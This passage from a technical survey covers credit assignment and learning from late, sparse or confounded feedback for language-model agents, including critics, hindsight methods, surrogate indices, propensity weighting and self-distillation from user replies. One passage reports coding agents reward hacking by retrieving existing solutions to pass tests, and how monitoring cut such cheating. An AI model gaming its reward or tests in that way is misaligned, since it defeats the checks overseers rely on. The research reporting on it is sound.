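The baseline penalises the correct diagnosis at step 12 as much as the mistake at step 18. Only other attempts, in which a correct diagnosis leads to a merge, can reverse this. Temporal differences give the mistake the largest penalty. They also give step 50 a penalty of 0.40, although opening the pull request did no harm, because the critic's estimate was still too high after the bad fix. The five changes add up to −0.77, the difference between the outcome and the first estimate.

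Everything depends on the critic noticing the mistake at step 18, and real critics often miss such changes. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated true values by restarting a model many times from points within its answers. The chance of success often jumped or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat. Part of the cause is that standard training gives the critic the same target, the final reward R, at every token. For estimates v₁ to v_T with average v̄, the training error splits into two parts:

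$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalises the critic for any change in its estimate. Training the critic at only three well-separated points in each answer reduced its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the point.

In the delivery-date example, a critic stuck at 0.77 would put the whole penalty on step 50 if λ were 0. If λ were 1, every step would get −0.77, and the critic would be no improvement over the baseline.

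Better critics can still make single attempts usable. *S3AC* (2026) reports stable training with one attempt per prompt on a 35-billion-weight model, but each update took 27–40% more time than with a group method, and it did not test agents that work over many turns. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trained critics for such agents, and success rates rose by up to 4.1 percentage points. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) replaces the final reward with the critic when updating the policy, which would be useful when verdicts are slow. However, that method needs repeated passes over the same tasks, which are not possible with a stream of new requests.

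### Redistributing the return

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns a late reward into many immediate ones. It trains a model on finished trajectories to predict the final return, meaning the total reward, from the steps so far. Zhang gives the credit for step t as the change in that prediction:

$$c_t = \hat R(s_{0:t}) - \hat R(s_{0:t-1})$$

The trainer then gives c_t as the reward at step t. With perfect predictions, these rewards in the delivery-date task would be the same kind of figures as temporal differences. RUDDER computes them differently, because its predictor learns directly from completed outcomes, while a temporal-difference critic learns partly from its own later estimates. Learning from completed outcomes avoids the slow backward spread of corrections, but the predictor needs enough finished trajectories to learn which events matter.

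RUDDER treats a change in the prediction as the value of the action, but sometimes the change reflects only new information about the situation. When the support agent looks up an order and discovers that the restaurant has closed, the predicted rating falls, even though the lookup was sensible. If the predictions are accurate, good and bad news should balance out over many orders. But the two may not balance in a small set of rated conversations, and the agent could learn to avoid looking things up.

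*TRACE* (2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents by rewarding useful progress at each turn as well as final success.

### Working backwards from the outcome

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the outcome to reassess earlier actions. If an action is more common in failed attempts than in attempts generally, it probably contributed to failure. For a yes-or-no outcome z, Bayes' rule makes this exact:

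$$P(z \mid s, a) = P(z \mid s)\,\frac{h(a \mid s, z)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here π is the usual probability of the action, and h is its probability once the outcome is known. Suppose that at step 18 the agent changes the display code in 20% of all attempts, but in 87% of the attempts that end in failure. If the chance of failure before the action is 15%, the chance after the change is 0.15 × 0.87 / 0.20, or about 65%. The change therefore lowers the chance of success by about 50 percentage points, which matches the critic's figure.

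Estimating h is hard because almost no two real tasks pass through the same situation, but language models can help. *RELACE* (2026) feeds each action back to the model with and without the known outcome in its context and compares the two probabilities. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also adapts the hindsight idea to steps in long tasks. Both methods depend on the model's revised probabilities matching what happens in successful and failed attempts. RELACE outperformed the methods it was compared with in a simulated household and a simulated shop, but its conclusion describes the scores as measures of relevance rather than of cause. *Self-Credit* (2026) prompts the model to identify its own critical turns, then checks them against successful and failed attempts at the same prompt, so it still needs repeated attempts.

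More data cannot always show whether an action caused an outcome or was only correlated with it. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical records, although an action raises the average reward by 0.5 in one and lowers it by 0.5 in the other. The records can match because something missing from them influences both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, a supervisor might give the support agent an unrecorded instruction to offer refunds only to customers who would have been satisfied anyway. The surest remedy is to restore the earlier situation and try another action, but this is only possible in settings such as a codebase, since a customer can't be returned to an earlier state.

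### Judging each step

A company can also pay for more verdicts. A *process reward model*, or step-level judge, gives each step its own score r_t, and the trainer can credit a step with the sum of the scores from there on. Zhang describes an alternative, PURE, which uses the worst later score:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}\right]$$

Using the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum prevents the coding agent from making up for its mistake at step 18 by adding many harmless steps that score well.

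Theory supports asking for more verdicts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an exponential gap between learning from outcomes alone and learning from feedback at every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) considers a middle course, in which someone gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of m equal segments of an H-step task. Its bound on the reward lost during learning depends on

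$$\alpha = e^{H r_{\max}/m} + e^{-H r_{\max}/m} + 2$$

where r_max is the largest reward for one step. For 50 steps worth at most 0.2 each, α is about 22,000 with one verdict and 9.5 with five. The reason is that a long segment can accumulate so much reward that the verdict is almost always yes, and a predictable verdict teaches little. These are worst-case results, and practical training can go much better: as Lambert noted, rewarding final answers alone beat step-by-step scoring in mathematics.

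Step-level judging assumes that the judge can recognise a good step before anyone knows the outcome. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 was poor at estimating a particular model's chance of success from a given point when simply asked to do so. Special training improved such estimates. An untrained judge may still catch an obvious error, but its scores add no information about what the customer thought.

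Judges are most useful for assessing behaviour that the final result doesn't show. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined coding agents whose reward depended only on whether the finished code passed its tests. The agents passed on 60% of all attempts but on 72% of those where they had retrieved an existing solution, so rewarding the outcome would encourage copying. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour during each attempt, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

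## Theory of late, missing and misleading outcomes

A trainer needs feedback before it can divide credit or blame among the actions that led to it. A deployed agent often has to learn before feedback arrives, from the few customers who give any, or from feedback that mostly reflects something other than the agent's actions, such as a slow courier. Statisticians encountered these problems earlier in medicine, advertising and job training. Many of their methods estimate how likely each result was to appear in the data, then give more weight to the results that were unlikely to appear.

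### What waiting costs

Theorists measure the cost of delay as *regret*, the reward a learner misses by not using the best single option from the start. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, define it for n decisions as

$$R_n = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a_t)$$

Here r_t(a) is the reward that option a would have earned at decision t, and a_t is the option the learner chose. If the best reply would have satisfied 700 of 1,000 customers and the support agent satisfied 650, the agent's regret is 50. The simplest setting is a *bandit* problem, in which the learner picks one option for each customer and sees only the result of that pick. Its picks don't affect later customers.

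How much delay hurts depends on how the world behaves. In the *stochastic* case, every customer is a random draw from the same population, and delay adds a limited amount to the regret:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

Δ_i is how much worse option i is than the best one, and G_i is the largest number of results for option i that are pending at any time. The method behind this bound keeps a queue of results for each option. When an ordinary learning algorithm picks a reply, it takes a result from that reply's queue. If the queue is empty, the agent keeps sending the reply until a result comes in. The order of the customers makes no difference, so delay does harm only through the extra sending. Suppose there are two replies, one with a satisfaction rate five percentage points lower, and at most 1,000 results are ever pending. Delay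 then reduces the number of satisfied customers by at most 50, however long the agent runs.

In the *adversarial* case, rewards can change in any way at all. Joulani and colleagues then run several copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own result before it decides again. With at most G results pending, G + 1 copies are enough, and each learns from only a fraction of the customers:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le (G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right)$$

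Here f(n) is the bound on regret without delay. It typically grows with √n, so delay multiplies the bound by √(G + 1), or about 32 when 1,000 results are pending.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that bandit learners have to pay this much, and later work found that they don't. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give an algorithm whose adversarial regret is, up to constants and logarithms,

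$$\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{D}$$

for K options, T decisions and a total delay of D. This matches the known lower limit. If each result arrives 1,000 customers late, the factor is about 23 with two options and between 5 and 6 with fifty. The algorithm also does nearly as well as possible in the stochastic case, and nobody has to know beforehand which case applies.

Real customers fall somewhere between the two cases, since their needs drift but not arbitrarily. The theory is therefore fairly encouraging about delay alone, if the world changes slowly compared with the wait. It is less encouraging about coding agents, because the stochastic bound assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. In the pull requests described earlier, the median rejection took about twenty times as long as the median merge, so early results would make the agent look better than it is. Bandit theory also treats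 each decision as separate, so it doesn't cover the long tasks of the previous section.

### Telling "not yet" from "never"

In online advertising, a click arrives at once, a purchase may follow weeks later, and no signal arrives when a customer decides not to buy. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) adds a second model to the usual one that predicts whether a customer will buy. The second model predicts how long the purchase will take, which helps determine whether a missing purchase is a real failure or it is too early to tell.

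The same approach works for code. Suppose a change eventually ships with probability p, after an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of m days. The chance that it has visibly shipped by day t is

$$p\left(1 - e^{-t/m}\right)$$

and the chance that a change still unshipped on day t will ship later is

$$\frac{p\,e^{-t/m}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-t/m}}$$

If 30% of changes finally ship and the mean delay is 10 days, the figures are as follows.

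| Age of the changes | Appear shipped | Chance that an unshipped change will still ship |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 5% | 26% |
| 5 days | 12% | 21% |
| 30 days | 29% | 2% |

Suppose a company compares changes that one model wrote five days ago with changes that an identical model wrote two days ago. The newer model appears less than half as good. A trainer who counted every unshipped change as a failure would push the weights away from whatever the newest model does.

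To correct for this, the trainer divides the visible rate by the share of eventual shipments that should have arrived by then, which is 18% on day 2 and 39% on day 5. The corrected estimate is 30% for both models. The correction also makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 changes, the standard error on day 2 is about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 once every outcome has arrived.

*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) builds a bandit problem on Chapelle's model. It assumes that the learner knows the distribution of delays, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains. A company can estimate this distribution from past data, or during use if all actions share it. But delays can easily differ between actions. Suppose a new model's changes still ship 30% of the time but take 5 days on average instead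 of 10. About 10% have shipped by day 2. Under the old delays, only 18% of the changes that eventually ship would have done so by then, so the trainer divides 10% by 18% and estimates a shipping rate of 55%. It would wrongly conclude that the new model's changes are much more likely to ship, when they only ship sooner.

The exponential distribution also fits pull request delays poorly. If delays were exponential with a median of one day, only about one merge in 16,000 would still be outstanding after two weeks. In the two projects described earlier, which had about that median, at least one in ten was still outstanding. Later advertising models estimate the shape of the delay distribution from the data instead. Chapelle's model also cannot represent a change that ships and is then withdrawn.

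In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of the purchases and other results that followed a click came within the first day, and the rest were spread over a month, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). Waiting the full 30 days gives correct labels but a badly outdated model. A system that updates continuously can instead record every change as a failure immediately, then add a second record, marked as a success, if the change ships. If a fraction p of changes ship, successes make up p/(1 + p) of the records, or 23% when p is 30%, so the trainer can calculate p from the share of successes.

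### Reusing results from an older model

Late outcomes are usually off-policy by the time they arrive. The correction mentioned earlier gives each old result an *importance weight*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,R\right]$$

Suppose the old support agent offered a phone call to 20% of customers and the new one offers it to 60%. Each old conversation with an offer gets a weight of 3, and each one without gets 0.5. If 80% of customers who get the offer are satisfied, and 50% of those who don't, the old agent's average was 56%. The weighted average is 68%, which is what the new agent would achieve. Weighting makes the estimate noisier, so the old conversations are only about as informative as half as many conversations with the new agent.

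For a long task, the trainer has to multiply the ratios for all the steps. If the new model is 10% more likely to take each of 50 actions, the whole trajectory gets a weight of 117, and if it is 10% less likely, the weight is 0.005. A few trajectories then dominate the estimate. The usual cap on the weights prevents this but biases the estimate.

Importance weights also correct only for changes in the model, not for non-stationarity such as a new refund policy.

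### Predicting the outcome from early signals

Another way to avoid the wait is to predict the final outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the final outcome. The other is historical. It records early signals and final outcomes, but not who was treated. The historical data give the *surrogate index*, the expected final outcome Y for given early signals S and background facts X:

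$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

In a randomised experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the treated group and the others:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S, X) \mid \text{treated}] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S, X) \mid \text{untreated}]$$

The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the treatment provides no further information about the outcome once the early signals and background facts are known. The relationship between signals and outcomes must also be the same in both datasets.

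Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and the record of who had received training at three others. An index of results from the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. The smaller errors are meaningful only if surrogacy holds, which researchers cannot check from the two datasets alone.

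It may fail for smaller school classes, for example. They may raise adult earnings partly through social and emotional skills that test scores don't capture, and an index based on test scores would then miss that part of the benefit.

For a coding agent, the index could rise while the true survival rate falls. Suppose that in past data 80% of changes merged without corrections survived a year, compared with 60% of those that needed corrections. A new model raises the share merged without corrections from 50% to 70%, so the index rises from 70% to 74%. But if the new model does this by writing plausible code with hidden faults, only 70% of its uncorrected changes might survive. The true survival rate would then fall from 70% to 67%. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

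More early signals make surrogacy more plausible because they capture more of the ways a treatment works. They may not help when a hidden cause affects both early and late results. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the surrogate index for cases where the hidden cause is unmeasured.

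### How often early signals mislead

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that the effects measured in A/B tests seldom change direction over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

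Content quality was one of the exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, and removing the rules against clickbait and pages full of advertising had the biggest effect. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Updates to a language model mostly change the quality of its answers, so the Netflix figure may be too optimistic for them. Two months is also short compared with the life of a codebase.

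*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a case where the index worked. With one month of data, the index gave estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue that were indistinguishable from the real results. Using only the first months' revenue to choose whom to target did not detectably beat the existing practice. An index can therefore be useful where a single early number is not, although Sigerson and colleagues note that their comparison of targeting by the index with targeting by the true outcome had little statistical power.

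Training on an index can also stop it from predicting the later outcome. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between users' activity after 7 days and after 60, then starts sending them a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day activity, which then no longer predicts 60-day activity. This is a form of reward hacking, and reinforcement learning applies the same pressure on a much larger scale.

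### Who gives a rating

Some outcomes exist but never reach the trainer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of records from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample exchanged about 36,000 messages with it in 6,300 conversations. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of the messages and in 2% of the conversations. Nam and colleagues think developers have little reason to interrupt their work to give a rating.

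The ratings described earlier suggested that people who give feedback are more satisfied with a product, and such people may also use it more. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed users of AI chatbots and found that 81.4% of those who finished the survey used a chatbot every day, compared with 28.7% of those who completed only part of it. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the groups, but only 20 of the partial respondents had rated it, so the survey could have missed a sizeable difference. Researchers often neglect bias from missing responses. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of work on students' evaluations of their teachers, found that only 22 of 421 studies discussed it.

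*Inverse-propensity weighting* can correct this bias if the company knows what makes a customer likely to leave a rating. Each rating counts in inverse proportion to its *propensity*, the chance p_i that a customer of that kind would leave one:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}} \frac{Y_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose the delivery company serves 600 regular customers and 400 new ones, and the agent satisfies 80% of the regular customers and 40% of the new ones. The true average satisfaction rate is 64%.

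| | Customers | Share who rate | Ratings | Positive ratings | Weight of each rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 600 | 10% | 60 | 48 | 10 |
| Newcomers | 400 | 2.5% | 10 | 4 | 40 |

The plain average of the 70 ratings is 74%. The weighted average is (48 × 10 + 4 × 40) / 1,000 = 64%, which is correct. But the weighted average depends heavily on ten newcomers, and if one of them had answered differently, it would have changed by 4 percentage points.

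Weighting fails when satisfaction affects who responds. Suppose 8 of the 160 satisfied newcomers leave a rating, but 2 of the 240 dissatisfied ones do. Newcomers still leave ten ratings, so the response rates look the same as before. Both the plain and the weighted average are now 80%, and the company cannot detect the error from the data. To find it, the company would have to contact a random sample of the customers who left no rating and persuade most of them to answer.

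### Satisfaction inferred from behaviour

Because few people click a rating button, several researchers have tried to infer satisfaction from what users do anyway. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of each user's reply to the assistant. It labeled about 7% of all messages negative and about 1% positive, which gave a signal more than 13 times as often as the rating buttons did. Its labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time.

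The mood of the messages correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether a developer was still using the assistant weeks later. The sample also left out anyone with ten or fewer requests, which probably excluded some people who had tried the assistant and given up. A frustrated message doesn't always mean that the answer was bad, because the developer may have misunderstood a correct one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined poorly written requests and refusals by the model as other possible causes of negative reactions.

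Silent behaviour is harder to interpret. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies the AI summaries shown above search results. The data include how long each user looked at the summary and the results, what they clicked and what they searched for next. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page is a sign that the user is satisfied. When the user reached the page from results below an AI summary, it may mean that the summary failed to answer the question or made the user curious to read more.

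STaRS prompts a language model to interpret each action in context before predicting a rating from 1 to 5. It was trained by reinforcement learning on searches for which users had answered a pop-up question about their satisfaction. On 1,318 other searches, its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings and an average error of 1.08 points. The best conventional method had a correlation of about 0.41 and an average error of 1.23 points.

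Behaviour therefore helps predict ratings, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of their variation. The predictions could show whether thousands of users are more satisfied on average, but they are too unreliable to judge a single answer. They also have the selection problem, since every rating came from someone who chose to answer the pop-up. Wang and colleagues suggest using the predicted ratings as a reward. Optimising for them could make them less reliable, as happens with a surrogate index, because a summary can discourage further clicks by sounding complete, whether or not it is correct.

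### What the system caused

Even a prompt and honest rating may mislead if something other than the agent's decision caused it. Suppose the support agent receives 1,000 easy complaints and 1,000 hard ones, and can hand any complaint to a human colleague. A colleague raises the chance that the customer is satisfied by 10 percentage points for both kinds, but the agent mostly hands over the hard ones.

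| | Satisfied, easy complaints | Satisfied, hard complaints | Satisfied, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed to a colleague | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 410 of 900 (46%) |
| Kept by the agent | 720 of 900 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 780 of 1,100 (71%) |

Overall, handing a complaint over appears to lower satisfaction by 25 points. This is an example of *confounding*, because the difficulty of the complaint affects both the choice of action and the result. A trainer who used the same baseline for every complaint would teach the agent to stop handing complaints over.

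If the records include each complaint's difficulty, inverse-propensity weighting solves the problem, using the probability of the action instead of the probability of a rating. The weighted averages are 65% for complaints handed over and 55% for the rest, which gives the true difference of 10 points. Weighting cannot help if the records omit the difficulty. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem on online platforms, where people with more free time are more active both this week and next year. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the radio service Pandora, a range of statistical methods that did not use the random assignment often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

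Language models have an advantage here because they normally pick their words by a random draw, and a company can store both the probabilities and the context that determined them. The trainer then knows the propensity of every action exactly. The advantage disappears if someone else, like the supervisor in the previous section, makes the choice for unrecorded reasons.

### Why some choices must be random

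Weighting also requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, which Athey and colleagues call overlap. If the agent always hands over hard complaints, the company has no results for hard complaints the agent handled itself, and no formula can supply them. Reinforcement learning tends to cause this problem because it makes successful actions more probable until the agent almost never chooses the alternatives. The remaining randomness may affect only the wording of a reply.

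The company therefore has to vary some decisions deliberately, which leaves some customers worse off. If the agent keeps a random 5% of 10,000 hard complaints, 50 more customers are dissatisfied than if it handed over every complaint, and the company can estimate the agent's success rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the agent keeps only 1%, 10 more customers are dissatisfied, but the standard error rises to 4.6 points. Randomising removes the bias from confounding but not the noise from late couriers and cold food, so the company still needs the large samples calculated in the previous section.

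The company also can't stop experimenting once it has found the better option. Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that a learner that drops an option entirely would never discover if it later became the best one. Their algorithm keeps trying rejected options at random. It halves the probability of trying an option each time enough new results confirm that it is worse, and doubles the probability if the option starts to look better. If results take months to arrive, the company will also learn months late that an option has improved.

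Random variation is useful beyond the next update. Gazi and colleagues recommend also analysing the data between deployments, so that people can redesign the system for the next one. A choice that loses a few customers today may produce data that helps people answer a question they only think of later.

Measuring slow outcomes requires keeping randomly assigned groups in place for a long time. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few can show whether a surrogate is reliable. Engineers have to maintain an old version for these experiments, and some users go without a better one. At least seven platforms nevertheless test single features for three months or more. This is harder with a model that changes every few hours. A company could keep some users on one frozen version for a year, but the comparison would measure the combined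 effect of the year's updates and would not show which of them helped.

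## Experiments that learn from recorded conversations

Few users rate an answer, but many react to it in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users retried a request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only about 1% expressed praise. A correction identifies the fault but doesn't provide the numerical reward used to compute the policy gradient.

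### Scoring an answer in hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) get the missing number from the model's ability to understand a complaint. Their method is a form of hindsight self-distillation, one of the two remedies Patel proposed for scarce data. It divides each conversation into triples (x, y, o), where x is the conversation up to and including a request, y is the model's answer and o is the user's next message.

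The method computes the probability of every token in y twice. The first time, the prompt contains only x. The second time, it also contains o, introduced as a future user message that should guide the answer. The model does not write a new answer. The advantage of token i is the change in its log-probability:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i, \qquad q_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, o), \qquad p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

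Here q and p are the token's probabilities with and without the follow-up in the prompt, and y with the subscript <i is the tokens before token i. Training shifts each token's probability in the direction the follow-up shifted it. This requires no value function or repeated attempts, so it suits deployment.

The same update also follows from a *distillation* loss, which trains a student model to match a teacher. In this case the teacher is the same model with the follow-up in its prompt:

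$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the bar means that the trainer holds the teacher fixed during each update. To see why the two views agree, take one position and write π(v) for the student's probability of token v and q(v) for the teacher's. The gradient of the loss is

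$$\nabla \sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_v \nabla\pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} + \sum_v \nabla \pi(v) = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,A(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)$$

where A(v) = log q(v) − log π(v). The sum of ∇π(v) is zero, for the same reason that baselines do not bias the policy gradient. Reducing the loss is therefore the same as following the policy gradient with A as the advantage. In their experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the token that appears in the answer instead of summing over all possible tokens. If the model wrote the answer itself, this gives the same gradient on average.

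### One complaint, token by token

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities in this table are made up to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
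| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |

The complaint makes "YES" slightly more probable, so training reinforces it. The answer goes wrong at the comma, where the model could have stopped. The comma's advantage is log(0.03/0.60), or −3.00. The later words are barely penalised because each token's advantage is calculated given the tokens before it, and after the comma, "water is wet" is the obvious continuation with or without the complaint. A single reward of −1 for the whole answer would have penalised "YES" as much as the comma.

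### When the method would maximise the user's reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward r(x, y), meaning how much the user values the answer. They assume that users choose their next message according to

$$p(o \mid x, y) \propto p(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y, o)}$$

where r(x, y, o) is the value to the user of continuing the conversation with message o, and r(x, y) is the average of this value over the messages the user might send. They also assume that the model, once it has seen the follow-up, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

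$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o) \propto p(o \mid x, y)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The advantage of the whole answer, averaged over possible follow-ups, is then

$$r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

where Z is the factor that makes the probabilities of the user's messages add up to 1.

This is weak support for the method, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer it only as an interpretation. Z depends on the answer, so it may not cancel when the trainer compares answers. For example, if one answer makes every possible continuation better by the same amount, r and log Z rise together and the answer gets no extra credit.

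Bayes' rule would also push the model the wrong way in the example. The complaint is much more likely after "YES, water is wet." than after a bare "YES", so seeing it raises the probability that the model gave the long answer. Hindsight credit assignment, described earlier, correctly counts such a rise against the action, whereas self-distillation counts it in the action's favour. Self-distillation works only because the prompt asks for a better answer rather than a guess at what the model said. The case for it therefore depends on experiments rather than on Bayes' rule.

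### Results from real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of user feedback. About 6,000 of its roughly 20,000 conversations contained no follow-up, and the remaining 14,000 provided about 50,000 triples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were off-policy, meaning that each trained model learned from complaints about another model's mistakes. The researchers could not correct for this with importance weights because they lacked the token probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

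| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

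AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use another language model to judge the answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, by at most 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse on ArenaHard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Most scores for the two Olmo models changed by less than one point.

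Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate ChatGPT's recorded answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying ChatGPT. The choice of conversations mattered more. When trained on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score on the hard prompts was 13.4, lower than before training.

Irrelevant follow-ups seem to do little damage. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. When the user asked for a more formal version instead, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages.

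### How much the follow-up adds

A model can improve by training on these conversations without learning much from the users' reactions. Jin and colleagues tested this with a related method. They had Llama-3.1-8B use the feedback to rewrite each answer that had drawn it, then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. A language model acting as the user preferred Llama's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. When Llama wrote its new answers without seeing the feedback, the figure still rose to 46.3%, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on the content of the feedback.

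The method also needed a separate reward model to remove bad rewrites. Without this filter, the gain shrank to 2.5 points.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that using the content of feedback could lower a model's scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, and smaller models were trained on those answers. On MT-Bench, a set of short questions, Mistral-7B scored 6.32 if GPT-4o-mini had seen the WildChat users' complaints and 5.77 if it had not. But on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, Mistral-7B scored 31.8 if GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints and 51.7 if it had not.

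One explanation the researchers suggest is that WildBench's requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely. Hindsight self-distillation carries the same risk, because a user who asks for a formal version of an email may have decided on that only after reading the draft, and the next user may want an informal one.

Some complaints are also undeserved. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model built from WildChat, treats negative reactions in conversations about safety as a source of noise, because users often object to correct refusals.

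### What the transcript leaves out

The 6,000 conversations with no follow-up made up about 30% of WildFeedback. Some of those users presumably had what they needed and others gave up, but the method cannot distinguish the two groups and learns from neither. Follow-ups come from a self-selected group of users, as ratings do.

Users also have to notice a mistake before they can complain about it. Suppose the food-delivery agent wrongly promises a refund within three days and the customer writes "Great, thanks!" Training on that reply won't discourage the promise and may reinforce it. The customer may return angry a week later, but in a new conversation. The triple contains only the next message in the old one. The same problem arises when a developer thanks a coding agent for a fix and discovers a month later that it was faulty.

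Benchmark gains also don't reliably show that users benefit. A language model that judges answers can miss the same plausible mistakes as a user, and none of the people in WildChat used the trained models. Jin and colleagues came closer to measuring user benefit by asking ten people to compare 50 pairs of answers each. The participants preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but they judged answers to other people's requests and had no stake in the results. Firmer evidence has to come from real customers, such as those of Meituan, which uses self-distillation in its customer service.

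### Learning from the code that users leave behind

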